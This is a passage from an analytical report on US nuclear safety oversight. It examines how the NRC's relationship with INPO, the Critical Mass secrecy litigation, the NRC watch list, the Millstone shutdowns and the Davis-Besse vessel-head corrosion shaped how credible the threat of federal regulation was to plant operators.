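The NRC did rely on INPO in one respect: it held back some of its own warnings when INPO had already alerted the companies. The NRC sent the industry about 90 information notices a year on problems that might affect several plants. Over two years it withheld about 12 others because of INPO's alerts, or roughly one in 16 of those it might have sent. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but dropped it when INPO issued its own report. The companies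 still got the warning, but the public did not, because INPO's reports are secret. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already reported the problem.

Special NRC teams of six to ten experienced inspectors examined how utilities managed their plants, and part of their job was to judge how effective INPO was. They visited three plants in fiscal 1979, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which the responsible NRC staff considered more comprehensive than their own.

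This is a documented case of the NRC reducing its oversight because of INPO's work, which the fifth test of a credible threat requires. But the whole industry benefited, including any utility that ignored what INPO told it, so the cut gave companies a reason to support INPO but a much weaker one to act on any particular finding.

### What the NRC may read

The NRC and INPO share information under memorandums of agreement, which are not legally binding. One dates from 1982, and they revised the terms in October 1988. The NRC may review INPO's work, and before issuing a notice about an event, it makes reasonable efforts to check whether INPO has covered that event. In return, the NRC protects INPO's documents from disclosure. The NRC may use meetings with INPO only to exchange information, not to get its advice on regulation.

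In 1990 a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing some of INPO's reports on its safety. That August the NRC told its senior resident inspectors to read every INPO evaluation of their plant promptly. They had to:

- record that they had read it;
- compare its conclusions with the NRC's own;
- check that the utility had reported any significant safety issue in it to the NRC;
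- tell a supervisor about important differences.

The inspectors could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If it raised an urgent safety question, the NRC could ask the utility what it had done about the problem. Staff told GAO they knew of no case in which an inspector's reading of an INPO evaluation had led the NRC to do so.

The ban on using the reports probably protects utilities less than it appears to. An NRC inspector who reads that a plant neglects its emergency pumps can go and look at them, and whatever the inspector finds is the NRC's own evidence and can support a violation. A manager who understands this has a reason to fix the pumps before the inspector reads the report, even though the NRC will never cite it.

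### The Critical Mass case

In 1984 Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project asked the NRC, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the reports INPO sends it on equipment failures and other events. The request did not cover INPO's evaluations of individual plants. The NRC refused, and the two sides fought in court for eight years.

The NRC and INPO argued that plant workers would speak less freely if the public could read the results. In the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), Judge Harry Edwards found that no worker had testified to this. He dismissed the only evidence, which came from officials of the two organizations, as "self-interested speculations". Workers were already talking to INPO even though they understood that their employers and federal regulators would review their comments.

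The NRC also conceded that it could require utilities to hand over the reports, so INPO could keep them secret from the government only as long as the NRC chose not to demand them. Judge Edwards thought that INPO would keep a "powerful incentive to cooperate" even if it lost, because cooperation let it show the NRC that self-regulation works. This is his inference, but it describes how a threat of replacement would work, by making INPO keep persuading the government that it deserves its role.

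The full court set that decision aside and ruled seven to four for the NRC. Under the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), commercial information that someone gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider does not customarily release it. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that a provider could now make information confidential by withholding it for long enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993).

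Critical Mass also alleged in court that the NRC had planned to greatly expand mandatory reporting by utilities, but gave up the plan when INPO agreed to run a voluntary system and let the agency see the results. If that is true, the industry avoided a binding rule on reporting much as it delayed one on training. The judges did not decide whether the allegation was true, because they held that the NRC was free to choose how it got its information.

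### How secrecy affects the threat

INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make staff less candid and utilities more defensive. It also said that a company that had to answer to the public might aim only to meet federal requirements, and that INPO would look like another regulator. Theorists associate these dangers with heavy-handed threats. No one tested INPO's prediction, and the lack of worker testimony in the Critical Mass case is a reason to be cautious about it.

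Keeping plants' grades secret removes some of the pressure that could lead the government to act. Newspapers, local officials and members of Congress cannot demand action over a poor grade they have never seen. Opponents of a new plant cannot cite such a grade in a licensing dispute either, and the board that hears these disputes generally considers only issues that the parties raise.

NRC inspectors, however, can read the evaluations, so secrecy probably weakens the threat of new laws or rules more than the threat to an individual plant. The threat to a plant still depends on inspectors and their supervisors reading the reports and following them up, which they did not always do in the early 1990s.

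### Public Citizen's comparison

Public Citizen obtained a set of INPO's secret evaluations. In December 1993 it compared 56 of them with the NRC's published assessments of the same plants, which summarized 12 to 24 months of inspections. The NRC had failed to address issues in all eight areas that INPO evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO found, and only 13 of the 35 that involved training and qualification.

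Public Citizen concluded that the NRC had abandoned tough regulation. In a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC (1994) replied that it does not evaluate some of the issues INPO raises in pursuit of excellence, as long as the plant meets the regulations.

The comparison came from Public Citizen, an opponent of nuclear power that would not say how it got the reports, and the newspaper could not confirm that they were genuine. But the NRC (1994), in its reply to Senator Howard Metzenbaum, checked all five findings for one plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and confirmed that Public Citizen had reported them accurately.

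| INPO's finding at Davis-Besse, January 1993 | Public Citizen's view of the NRC's assessment | The NRC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teamwork and communication during simulated events | Did not address it | Inspectors had noted similar concerns, but these caused few actual events |
| Late or missing reports of equipment failures to an INPO database | Did not address it | INPO requires these reports, and the NRC does not |
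| Doubtful accuracy in measuring workers' radiation doses | Did not address it | The NRC had missed it, but it was minor |
| Radiation technicians unaware of lessons from past overexposures | Contradicted it | INPO had made only a spot check, and technicians were generally good |
| Too little testing of workers' practical skills with radiation | Contradicted it | Inspectors had seen problems in workers' performance that implied weak training |

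The radiation measurements are a small piece of evidence against the claim that INPO's authority comes from the NRC. Federal inspectors had not noticed the problem, and the NRC considered it of little regulatory importance, yet the company promptly began correcting it after INPO raised it. But the problem was probably easy to fix, and the resident inspector did read INPO's report. This one case is also weak evidence of how the company would have treated an expensive finding.

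The finding on teamwork and communication shows how a weakness that INPO identifies can later contribute to a federal violation. In April 1993, three months after the evaluation, operators at the shut-down plant accidentally sent about 13,570 gallons of reactor coolant to a storage tank. The NRC cited the company for failing to prevent a similar event in December from recurring, and its inspectors listed poor communication among the weaknesses. A manager who remembered INPO's warning would have had a practical reason to take the next one more seriously.

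The NRC's review also found that the resident inspector had read the INPO report, but the supervisor who was supposed to read it had not. The NRC found similar lapses at other sites, so a utility could not assume that senior NRC staff would notice a poor evaluation.

Other critics doubted both organizations. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) concluded that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to regulate the industry, which would make any threat from it less credible. Lochbaum (2008) argued that long shutdowns at plants such as Davis-Besse and D. C. Cook in Michigan showed that INPO had failed to enforce its standards there, because a plant that breaks the NRC's rules has already fallen below INPO's higher standards. This argument counts only INPO's failures and leaves out plants that recovered after an INPO warning. But at the plants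 Lochbaum named, INPO's pressure and the risk of federal action together were not enough to keep performance up to INPO's standards.

### The cost of the NRC's attention

Ten months after Public Citizen accused the NRC of becoming too lenient, INPO complained that NRC officials, especially in the regional offices, were interfering too much in the work of plant managers. INPO accepted that the NRC could put pressure on a utility whose plant was performing badly, but wanted each utility to decide how to improve. The NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, according to Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review*.

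The complaint suggests that utilities wanted less attention from the NRC, which is necessary for the threat to work. It does not show that they tried to avoid that attention by satisfying INPO, because an industry that simply wanted lighter regulation would have made the same complaint.

Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chairman, gave a more concrete example at the agency's March 2026 conference. After leaving the NRC for the utility Southern Nuclear, he reviewed a list of the company's planned outage work. Almost $1 million of that work was there only because NRC inspectors had asked questions, though they had found no violation. In the NRC transcript, Nieh complains that the company could have spent the money on more reliable equipment.

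That sum is probably more than twice the maximum fine for one violation on one day. If Southern Nuclear was typical, utilities respond when the NRC merely shows interest, well before any sanction. The story is one man's recollection, told to argue that inspectors should concentrate on serious risks, and it concerns the NRC's questions, not INPO's. Still, a manager willing to spend that much to satisfy an inspector would have good reason to spend a smaller sum resolving an INPO finding that might lead to similar questions.

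Utility executives sometimes hear from both the NRC and INPO at the same event. In November 1996 the NRC chairman addressed INPO's annual conference of chief executives in Atlanta and told them what the agency expected of their companies. An executive who came home determined to improve a plant might have found it hard to say whether the NRC or INPO had been more persuasive.

### Testimony from 2026

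Robert Willard, INPO's president, told the March 2026 session that INPO was much more open with the NRC than it had been 13 years earlier, when it was not very open. He was referring to INPO's view of "industry performance", which may not include the grades of individual plants. If INPO shares more about particular plants, a utility that neglects its findings runs a greater risk than before. The NRC would still need enough inspectors to follow up on what it learned, and it plans to carry out fewer inspections.

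Maria Korsnick, who heads the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, expected the industry to keep up its standards as the NRC withdraws. She said that where either the NRC or INPO looks less closely, companies ask whether they should assess themselves more. She is in effect predicting that utilities will work just as hard under a weaker threat. If plants are still doing the costly, less visible parts of their safety work after several years of lighter inspection, that will be much better evidence than her assurance.

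Statements like these cannot show what motivates a plant manager. The speakers shared a stage with their regulator and had good reason to praise it, and nobody asked Willard whether his members would listen to INPO as closely without the NRC. Even a candid answer would have been a guess, because no US utility executive has run a commercial reactor without federal oversight. Managers also act for several reasons at once. One might say in a confidential interview that fear of the NRC was among them, but that would not show how much it mattered.

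### The start-ups outside INPO

New reactor companies are in a different position, because they can still decide whether to join. As of April 2026, INPO's program for suppliers had 11 reactor vendors, including Westinghouse and several newer firms. It had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Camacho also asked the nine companies in the federal pilot program about their plans:

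| Position on INPO | Companies |
|---|---|
| Already in the supplier program | Natura Resources |
| Hoped to join, perhaps in 2026 | Oklo |
| Made no commitment but left it open | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
| Replied without saying whether they would join | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

Aalo linked INPO to the NRC most directly. It wants to know how the NRC will oversee its reactors before it commits to INPO. It may be waiting to see whether the NRC will be strict enough to make INPO's help worth having, as the claim would predict. Or the reason may be practical, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants and Aalo cannot tell which of them will suit a very small one until it knows the federal rules. Meanwhile, Aalo said it was using INPO's best practices, which it can do without letting INPO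 inspect it.

Scott Morris, the former NRC official, had a simpler explanation, which was that these companies want to make money and question anything that does not directly contribute to profits. Established utilities have seen the benefits of INPO's work. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A company with only a design on paper hasn't seen those benefits and may see INPO as more red tape.

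The start-ups may change their minds about joining INPO as they build. Insurers use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and several of these companies want to run their own plants and will need trained operators. A company preparing to run a commercial plant will face its insurer's demands at about the same time as the NRC's. If many start-ups join then, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the NRC, the insurers or the need for help.

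## The NRC watch list and the Millstone shutdowns

From 1986 to 1998 the NRC published a watch list of the nuclear plants whose performance concerned it most. The NRC added plants as they declined and removed them as they recovered, so the list gives some idea of how utilities behaved as federal attention to their plants rose and fell. In 1996 the NRC moved the three reactors at the Millstone station in Connecticut into the list's most serious category, and their owner spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it could restart two of them.

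### How the NRC graded plants

The NRC evaluated plants through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), which GAO described in a 1997 audit of how the agency dealt with problem plants. Inspectors stationed at each plant wrote a report about every six weeks. Every 12 to 24 months, a board of three NRC managers combined these reports with enforcement records, equipment data and outside assessments, and rated the plant in areas such as operations, maintenance and engineering.

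The agency's most senior managers also met twice a year to discuss the plants that concerned them most. The NRC began these meetings after the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators in June 1985. If a plant's performance was declining, the managers could send its owner a "trending letter" as a warning or put the plant on the watch list. *Summary of the NRC Senior Management Meeting* (McCree, 1997) gives the list's three categories.

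| Category | Status of the plant | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed from the list after fixing its problems | Returned to ordinary monitoring by the regional office |
| 2 | Allowed to operate, but with weaknesses | Watched it closely until it had performed better for some time |
| 3 | Shut down, with significant weaknesses | Refused a restart until the owner showed substantial improvement |

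The managers also had eight performance indicators, including unplanned automatic shutdowns and safety system failures. In November 1986, INPO had urged the NRC's chairman to use the industry's own data rather than adopt a separate set of indicators for formal regulatory use. The NRC went ahead, but dropped a measure of overdue maintenance after the industry objected. INPO may have feared that the NRC would start duplicating its work, as the utilities had feared in the training dispute two years earlier.

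### Which plants were on the list

In the 11 years to May 1997, the NRC put 41 reactors, 37 percent of the country's total, on its watch list, and 24 of them stayed there for at least two years. The list had 14 reactors in May 1997, the most since 1988. The NRC had added eight of those at one meeting that January, when people inside and outside the agency were closely scrutinizing its methods, so the increase may reflect a stricter NRC as well as worse plants.

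| Plant | Time on the list, as of early 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden 2 and 3, Illinois | June 1987 to December 1988, and from January 1992 | Improved slowly and unevenly |
| Zion 1 and 2, Illinois | January 1991 to January 1993, and from January 1997 | Stopped improving soon after leaving the list |
| Indian Point 3, New York | From June 1993 | Restarted in 1995, then had more equipment problems |
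| Salem 1 and 2, New Jersey | From January 1997 | The owner had already shut both reactors in mid-1995 |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Never | Received three trending letters in a row and shut down in 1994 |

The NRC was inconsistent about which plants it listed. The consulting firm Arthur Andersen reviewed the process for the agency in 1996 and identified ten unlisted plants with indicators similar to those of listed ones. Most of the NRC managers and utility executives it interviewed thought the listed plants belonged on the list, according to NRC (1997). A struggling company therefore had little reason to think the list was unfair, but could reasonably hope to stay off it for years.

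According to a 1999 NRC announcement, the agency issued its last watch list in July 1998 and suspended SALP that September. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced both in 2000.

### What listing changed

An NRC study compared reactors on the watch list with ones the agency considered good performers. The listed reactors had worse indicators, and these had often declined significantly one to two years before the listing. But one listed reactor had about the same indicators as one the NRC had recognized as a good performer for almost four years. The official who ran the study thought managers at the good performer were reporting more problems than they had to.

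As GAO describes it, this study shows how late the NRC acted, but not how listing affected a plant's later performance, its costs or its owner's share price. A simple comparison of plants before and after listing would also be misleading, because the NRC listed plants when they were doing badly and some would have recovered anyway.

Commonwealth Edison ran six nuclear stations in Illinois, including Dresden, Zion and LaSalle. Zion improved enough to leave the watch list in 1993, then stalled. LaSalle received a trending letter for declining performance in January 1994 and had halted the decline a year later, but in June 1996 large quantities of foam sealant got into a tunnel that supplied water to safety equipment. At their January 1997 meeting, the NRC's senior managers remarked that the company tended to concentrate on whichever plants were getting the most NRC attention. They thought this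 might explain why its plants kept improving and declining.

If the NRC managers were right, the company focused its effort on the plants that federal regulators were watching, even though INPO was evaluating its plants throughout. That would support the claim that utilities respond to a threat to a specific plant. It would also show a limit of the threat, because the company seems to have improved one plant partly by neglecting others. But this is only the managers' interpretation, and they had reason to believe that their own attention worked.

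INPO's advice and the NRC's pressure also worked together at these plants. After the NRC found serious problems at several Commonwealth Edison stations in 1996, the company had a team of industry peers and INPO representatives assess LaSalle and Zion. The team blamed poor leadership and a lack of teamwork, trust and accountability, which matched what NRC inspectors had observed. The company also set aside roughly $200 million more for improvements across its nuclear plants.

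### Millstone's long decline

Northeast Utilities owned the Millstone plant, on Long Island Sound near New London, in the 1990s. In June 1991 the NRC's senior managers noted that performance at all three reactors had been declining for two years. They discussed Millstone at almost every meeting after that, but did not put it on the watch list until January 1996. From 1989, key safety systems at Unit 2 failed about seven times a year, compared with an industry average of about three.

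An incident in 1993 shows how patient the NRC was. Between May 24 and August 5, workers at Unit 2 tried about 30 times to repair a leaking valve while the reactor kept running. They damaged the valve so badly that the company had to shut the reactor down. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant had recommended a shutdown during the repairs, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one.

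The NRC later called the company's conduct "egregious" and fined it $237,500 for ten weeks of risky repairs. The agency estimated at the time that a shutdown cost a plant's owner between $249,000 and $310,000 a day, more than the entire fine.

The company also kept promising to do better. The NRC's inspector general found that the company's managers would respond to a problem with a "grandiose" plan, and that the NRC would then wait a year or two to see whether the plan worked. In March 1995 senior NRC officials took their concerns to the company's board. The company replaced many senior managers, but the NRC still did not get the improvements it wanted.

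### What INPO had found

Public Citizen's 1993 comparison of INPO and NRC reports covered Millstone. Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut then asked the NRC why its findings differed from INPO's. In January 1994 the NRC assured him that it was concerned about professionalism in the control room and releases of liquid radioactive waste, evidently among the points he had raised. It promised to compare each of INPO's major findings at Millstone with its own reports. So both the NRC and a US senator knew two years before the crisis that INPO had found weaknesses at Millstone.

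A special NRC inspection in the spring of 1996 provides the best evidence of how the company responded. According to GAO, the inspectors found that the company's own audits and "third-party reviews" had generally identified weaknesses well, but that managers had often been slow to respond and had left the work incomplete. The NRC uses "third-party reviews" to mean outside reviews such as INPO's, so Millstone's managers had probably neglected some of INPO's findings.

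If so, Millstone's managers neglected INPO's warnings while the NRC was watching, and for years the threat of federal action did little to make them listen. But the inspectors did not name INPO, and it is unclear whether INPO had noticed the most serious problem: for years the company had operated Unit 2 in ways that did not match the design the NRC had approved. The NRC's inspectors at the plant had not realized how extensive the mismatch was.

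### The complaint about spent fuel

The engineer George Galatis complained about how Millstone handled the used fuel from Unit 1. Used fuel stays hot after it leaves the reactor, so plants keep it in a deep pool of water with its own cooling systems. In September 1995 the NRC received a letter on behalf of Galatis and the citizens' group We the People that called for an impartial review of the pool, according to the NRC's record of its reply.

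That fall, NRC investigators found potential violations in the way the company refueled Unit 1 and ran the pool's cooling systems. NRC (1998) explains that these practices were inconsistent with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how the plant is supposed to be built and run. The shutdowns followed over the next few months:

- **November 1995:** The company shut Unit 1 for a planned refueling. In December the NRC demanded assurance, before any restart, that the company would run the reactor according to its license.
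- **January 1996:** The NRC put all three reactors on the watch list in Category 2.
- **February and March 1996:** The company shut Unit 2 because of a suspected design fault in a safety system, and Unit 3 because of a problem with a valve that helps seal the containment building.
- **June 1996:** The NRC moved all three reactors to Category 3, so none could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

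*Time* ran a cover story on Millstone in early 1996, headlined "Blowing the Whistle on Nuclear Safety". *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in the local newspaper The Day, argues that the NRC cracked down hard only after pressure from the media and politicians grew. The Day credits its own reporters with much of the coverage, so it has an interest in this account.

The order of events only partly supports *The Day*. The *Time* story cannot have caused the January listing, which came before it, but the harshest measures came after the story. Galatis probably mattered more than either publication, because his complaint reached the NRC before the agency had found the violations at Unit 1. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, later said that the agency had been too quick to stop inspecting plants against their approved designs. Without an insider's complaint, the NRC might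 have taken much longer to discover how far Millstone had departed from its approved designs.

Other employees had been raising safety concerns since the late 1980s, and some had complained of harassment. The NRC examined one case at Unit 1 in a review of alleged discrimination. An employee had to judge whether a valve would still seal but had no money to test it. The employee concluded that the valve would leak after 22 years without maintenance, and wrote up two options, the more cautious of which was to shut the plant down.

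### The conditions for restarting

The company shut down all three Millstone reactors without an NRC order, and the NRC then used its power to refuse a restart. By 1997, according to GAO, the agency had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in 1987. A senior NRC official told GAO that Millstone Unit 2 had been operating safely until the company closed it, and that the agency became more aggressive afterward. The NRC was therefore much less of a threat to a badly run plant that kept running than to one that had already shut down.

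The NRC set its main conditions in two orders. In August 1996 it required the company to have an independent contractor check its work on the plants' design and on correcting faults. The company chose the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy. In October the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to accept outside oversight of it (NRC, 1996). The company chose Little Harbor Consultants to provide that oversight. The NRC also set up a special office for Millstone.

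Meanwhile, Northeast Utilities had overhauled the management of its nuclear business, which lost its president and all but one of its vice presidents in September 1996. Bruce Kenyon, the new president, asked other utilities to lend him managers, which no one had done before, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Virginia Power sent a team to lead the recovery of Unit 2, and PECO Energy and Carolina Power & Light sent teams for the other two reactors.

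The utilities that helped may have wanted to do a fellow company a favor, but their own interests were also at stake. Because of what it found at Millstone, the NRC was requiring the owners of all 110 US reactors to certify that they were maintaining their plants according to the approved designs, which created work even for well-run companies.

The commissioners met in May and June 1998 to consider letting Unit 3 restart. NRC staff supported the restart on condition that outside oversight continue, and the unit restarted that summer after more than two years offline. Unit 2 was still shut down at the end of the year, when *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Travers, 1998) listed the remaining work. Unit 2 returned to service in 1999. Unit 1 never restarted, because Northeast Utilities decided that it was not worth the expense.

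### What the shutdowns cost

Being offline for 26 months would have cost about $200 million to $245 million for Unit 3 alone, at the NRC's estimate of $249,000 to $310,000 a day. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company also spent more than $500 million making Units 2 and 3 match their design records, which took about 300 people at each reactor two years. Steinberg, in *Nuclear Contamination in Connecticut*, puts repairs and replacement power at over $1 billion. Steinberg was writing for an activist magazine, but the other figures make that total plausible.

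Fines were a small part of the cost. Unit 2's fines never exceeded $325,000 in any year between 1989 and 1996, although that was well above the industry average, which was at most $37,000 per reactor. By January 1997 the NRC had collected more than 60 possible enforcement issues at Millstone and expected to impose a substantial penalty. That spring it still had not resolved violations from 1995, partly because it was coordinating with federal prosecutors who were considering criminal charges.

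In June 1996 the rating agency Standard & Poor's was reviewing Connecticut Light & Power, a Northeast Utilities subsidiary, for a possible downgrade because of Millstone (the notice is in the NRC's files). The subsidiary had about $1.9 billion of debt. Northeast Utilities later broke up its power-generating business and auctioned it off. By 2000, Dominion Resources was planning to buy Millstone, according to NEAC, Connecticut's nuclear advisory council.

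### Why the managers took the risk

Even a threat this expensive did not make the company act sooner. In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that this was because the people making the decisions had little to lose, while the loss would fall on shareholders, customers and the public. Management adopted a cost-cutting strategy in the mid-1980s and pursued it for a decade, although the risk of an NRC shutdown kept growing. MacAvoy and Rosenthal report in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* that the company's earnings, share price and executive pay all rose in the years before the shutdown.

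To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose neglecting maintenance saves a company $30 million a year but creates a 5 percent chance each year of a shutdown costing $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the shareholders are worse off. But an executive whose bonus depends on the savings, and who plans to leave after five years, has a 77 percent chance of leaving before a shutdown.

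Kenyon disagreed that cost cutting was to blame. He said Millstone had resources in line with the rest of the industry's, but poor leaders had spent them badly. As the company's new head, he had no need to defend his predecessors, but he had an interest in presenting the problem as one that new leaders could solve. But an independent auditor working for Connecticut traced the crisis to cost-cutting decisions in the late 1980s, when managers postponed maintenance and chose to operate close to the regulatory limit. A consultant reported in December 1996 that the company's bonus plans put too much weight on cost and production.

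The bonuses matter because economic models of regulatory threats treat a company as a single decision-maker that bears the full cost of a sanction. At Millstone, the cost fell mostly on people other than the executives, at least until the executives lost their jobs in 1996. INPO's methods are better aimed at executives than the NRC's, since INPO shows a plant's grade to its chief executive and the executive's peers, but they evidently were not enough at Millstone either.

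### GAO's criticism of the NRC

GAO studied Millstone, Salem and Cooper at the request of Senators Lieberman and Joseph Biden. It found that the NRC had known about serious problems at all three plants for years, but had forced the owners to fix them only after the owners had chosen to shut the plants down. At Salem, the NRC required the owner to resolve 43 technical problems before a restart. All but five had existed while the reactors were running, and two had lasted six or seven years.

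GAO gave several reasons for the delays. The NRC trusted that a plant's backup systems would keep it safe even when some equipment did not work. It had no precise definition of a safe plant, so inspectors disagreed about when to act. It also accepted owners' promises to correct problems. After Cooper's 1994 shutdown, the NRC let the plant restart based largely on the owner's plans, and a later audit found that the owner had not made many of the promised corrections.

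The NRC also avoided judging a plant's managers, although it agreed that good management was vital to safety. It had dropped management from its inspection program in the early 1990s, and officials told GAO that the agency lacked the skills to assess it. INPO did judge management, so it could find weaknesses that the NRC was poorly prepared to act on. At Salem, for example, INPO faulted managers over an incident in April 1994, when marsh grass clogged the plant's cooling-water intake, but the reactors did not shut down for long repairs until the following year.

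The NRC replied that none of the problems had been serious enough to justify closing a running plant. It accepted the general direction of GAO's recommendations, which included assessing managers and telling owners in advance what sanctions they would face for missing a deadline. Two years later GAO (1999) still described the agency's oversight as inadequate and slow.

GAO chose these three plants because they had serious problems, so the sample cannot show how often the NRC acted too slowly. It would have left out any plant that recovered after a quiet warning. The NRC told GAO that its senior managers had discussed 43 other plants without ever putting them on the watch list, and some of those may have improved because their owners knew about the discussions.

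### How other companies reacted

The company that ran Millstone neglected problems for years and paid modest fines until 1996, after which the plant's three reactors sat idle and the management team was ruined. If companies judge a threat by the regulator's past conduct, Millstone should have weakened the plant-level threat until 1996 and strengthened it from then on.

Other owners may have learned from Millstone that it was safer to stop early than to wait for the NRC. By January 1997 the owners of Crystal River 3 in Florida and of LaSalle had both chosen to keep their reactors shut while they dealt with engineering and staff problems, and the NRC's senior managers praised both decisions as cautious. Maine Yankee, a small company whose plant had also shut down, agreed to bring in managers from Entergy, a larger utility. But each plant had faults that needed repair, and the NRC had begun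 looking much harder at whether plants matched their designs, so the owners might have done the same without Millstone's example.

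## Davis-Besse and the reduction of federal inspection

GAO accused the NRC of being too lenient in a 1997 audit of Millstone and two other plants, and a year later the senators who wrote the agency's budget thought it was too heavy-handed. The NRC changed its system for judging plants in 2000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the top of a reactor that the new system had rated as sound. In 2026 the agency decided to inspect every plant much less. Each event affected how well the NRC could detect a failing company, and so how credible the threat of federal regulation was.

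### The budget threat of 1998

In early June 1998 the NRC learned that the Senate Appropriations Committee would consider eliminating more than 700 of its 2,934 staff. Jackson (1998) objected in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that more than 500 of those jobs were in nuclear plant oversight, and that losing them would remove nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety. The committee's draft report had compared the NRC's oversight program with those of France and Japan combined. Jackson replied that France had one national utility with three standard reactor designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

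The House and Senate then passed bills with much smaller cuts. The NRC had asked for $488.6 million, and the Senate approved $470.8 million, about 4 percent less. The agency still expected to cut back reactor inspections. In its testimony that July, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues* (1998), the NRC described the two bills "as a catalyst" for faster reform.

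The industry had wanted much of this reform. Jackson recognized many of the committee's complaints as ones the nuclear industry had long made, and the Innovation Reform Project (2026) also traces the new oversight process to industry complaints that Congress took up. Joe Colvin, who led the industry's trade association, urged senators to authorize the NRC's budget one year at a time, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. But pressure from Congress probably sped up the change more than it caused it, because the NRC had begun reviewing its methods before the budget fight, and critics on both sides considered the watch list subjective.

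In this case the regulator, the NRC, was under threat. A utility that finds the NRC too strict can complain to Congress, which controls its budget. If INPO's authority depends partly on the NRC, it also depends on how strict Congress will let the NRC be.

### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The Reactor Oversight Process covers seven subjects, which the agency calls cornerstones, ranging from preventing the events that start accidents to guarding the site against sabotage. The evidence comes from inspections and from performance indicators, which are figures that companies report themselves, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns or the amount of cooling water that leaks. The process has four main steps:

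1. Inspectors carry out the baseline inspection, the minimum program that every plant receives, by checking samples of equipment and work.
2. If they find a failing, they decide whether it is more than minor and so belongs in the inspection report.
3. The NRC estimates how much a more serious failing reduced the plant's margin of safety, and gives it a color from green to red.
4. Each quarter the agency enters the colors of the findings and the indicators in a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how it will respond.

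A plant with only green results is in the first column of the matrix and receives only the baseline inspection. Worse results move it to later columns, where it gets more inspections and attention from senior officials. Reactors were in the first column 80 percent of the time during the first decade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017). The group often criticizes the NRC, but it considered this process much better than the old one, which had no fixed response to a decline.

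Fixed responses make the threat to an individual plant more predictable, because a manager can look up how the NRC will respond to a white finding. But the matrix does not use INPO's grades, so a plant that INPO considers weak can stay in the first column as long as its findings and indicators are green.

### A hole in the reactor vessel head

FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant, on Lake Erie, has a reactor whose cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The water is under high pressure in a steel vessel. In 2002 the vessel's lid, or head, was an 80-ton steel cap 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the rods that slow or stop the reaction. The damage, as GAO explained in a 2004 report, happened in stages:

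1. Some of the nozzles cracked all the way through.
2. Cooling water leaked out onto the head. Such water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry boric acid, which does not corrode steel.
3. Some of the acid stayed liquid and ate into the carbon steel below.

The NRC and the industry had known for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and there were many warning signs at Davis-Besse. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in mid-1998. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, still several times the old rate. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid 28 times from the plant's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. The acid also clogged radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust.

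NRC inspectors knew about these signs but did not realize what they meant. The leak rate did not alarm them because the agency allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of unidentified leakage. It allowed none from the vessel head, but nobody had traced the leak there. A FirstEnergy official said that during a refueling shutdown in 2000 he showed an inspector a report with photographs of rust-colored acid on the head. The inspector did not remember seeing it and said he would not have thought the condition significant. FirstEnergy's records wrongly indicated that workers had then cleaned the head.

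### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack is more dangerous than a lengthwise one because the nozzle could break off and let the cooling water escape. That August the NRC sent a bulletin asking the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why waiting was safe. A bulletin requires only an answer, yet the owners of all but two of those reactors planned to inspect by the deadline. The exceptions were Davis-Besse and a reactor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. The Cook reactor had recently been shut for about a month, and the NRC allowed it to wait until mid-January.

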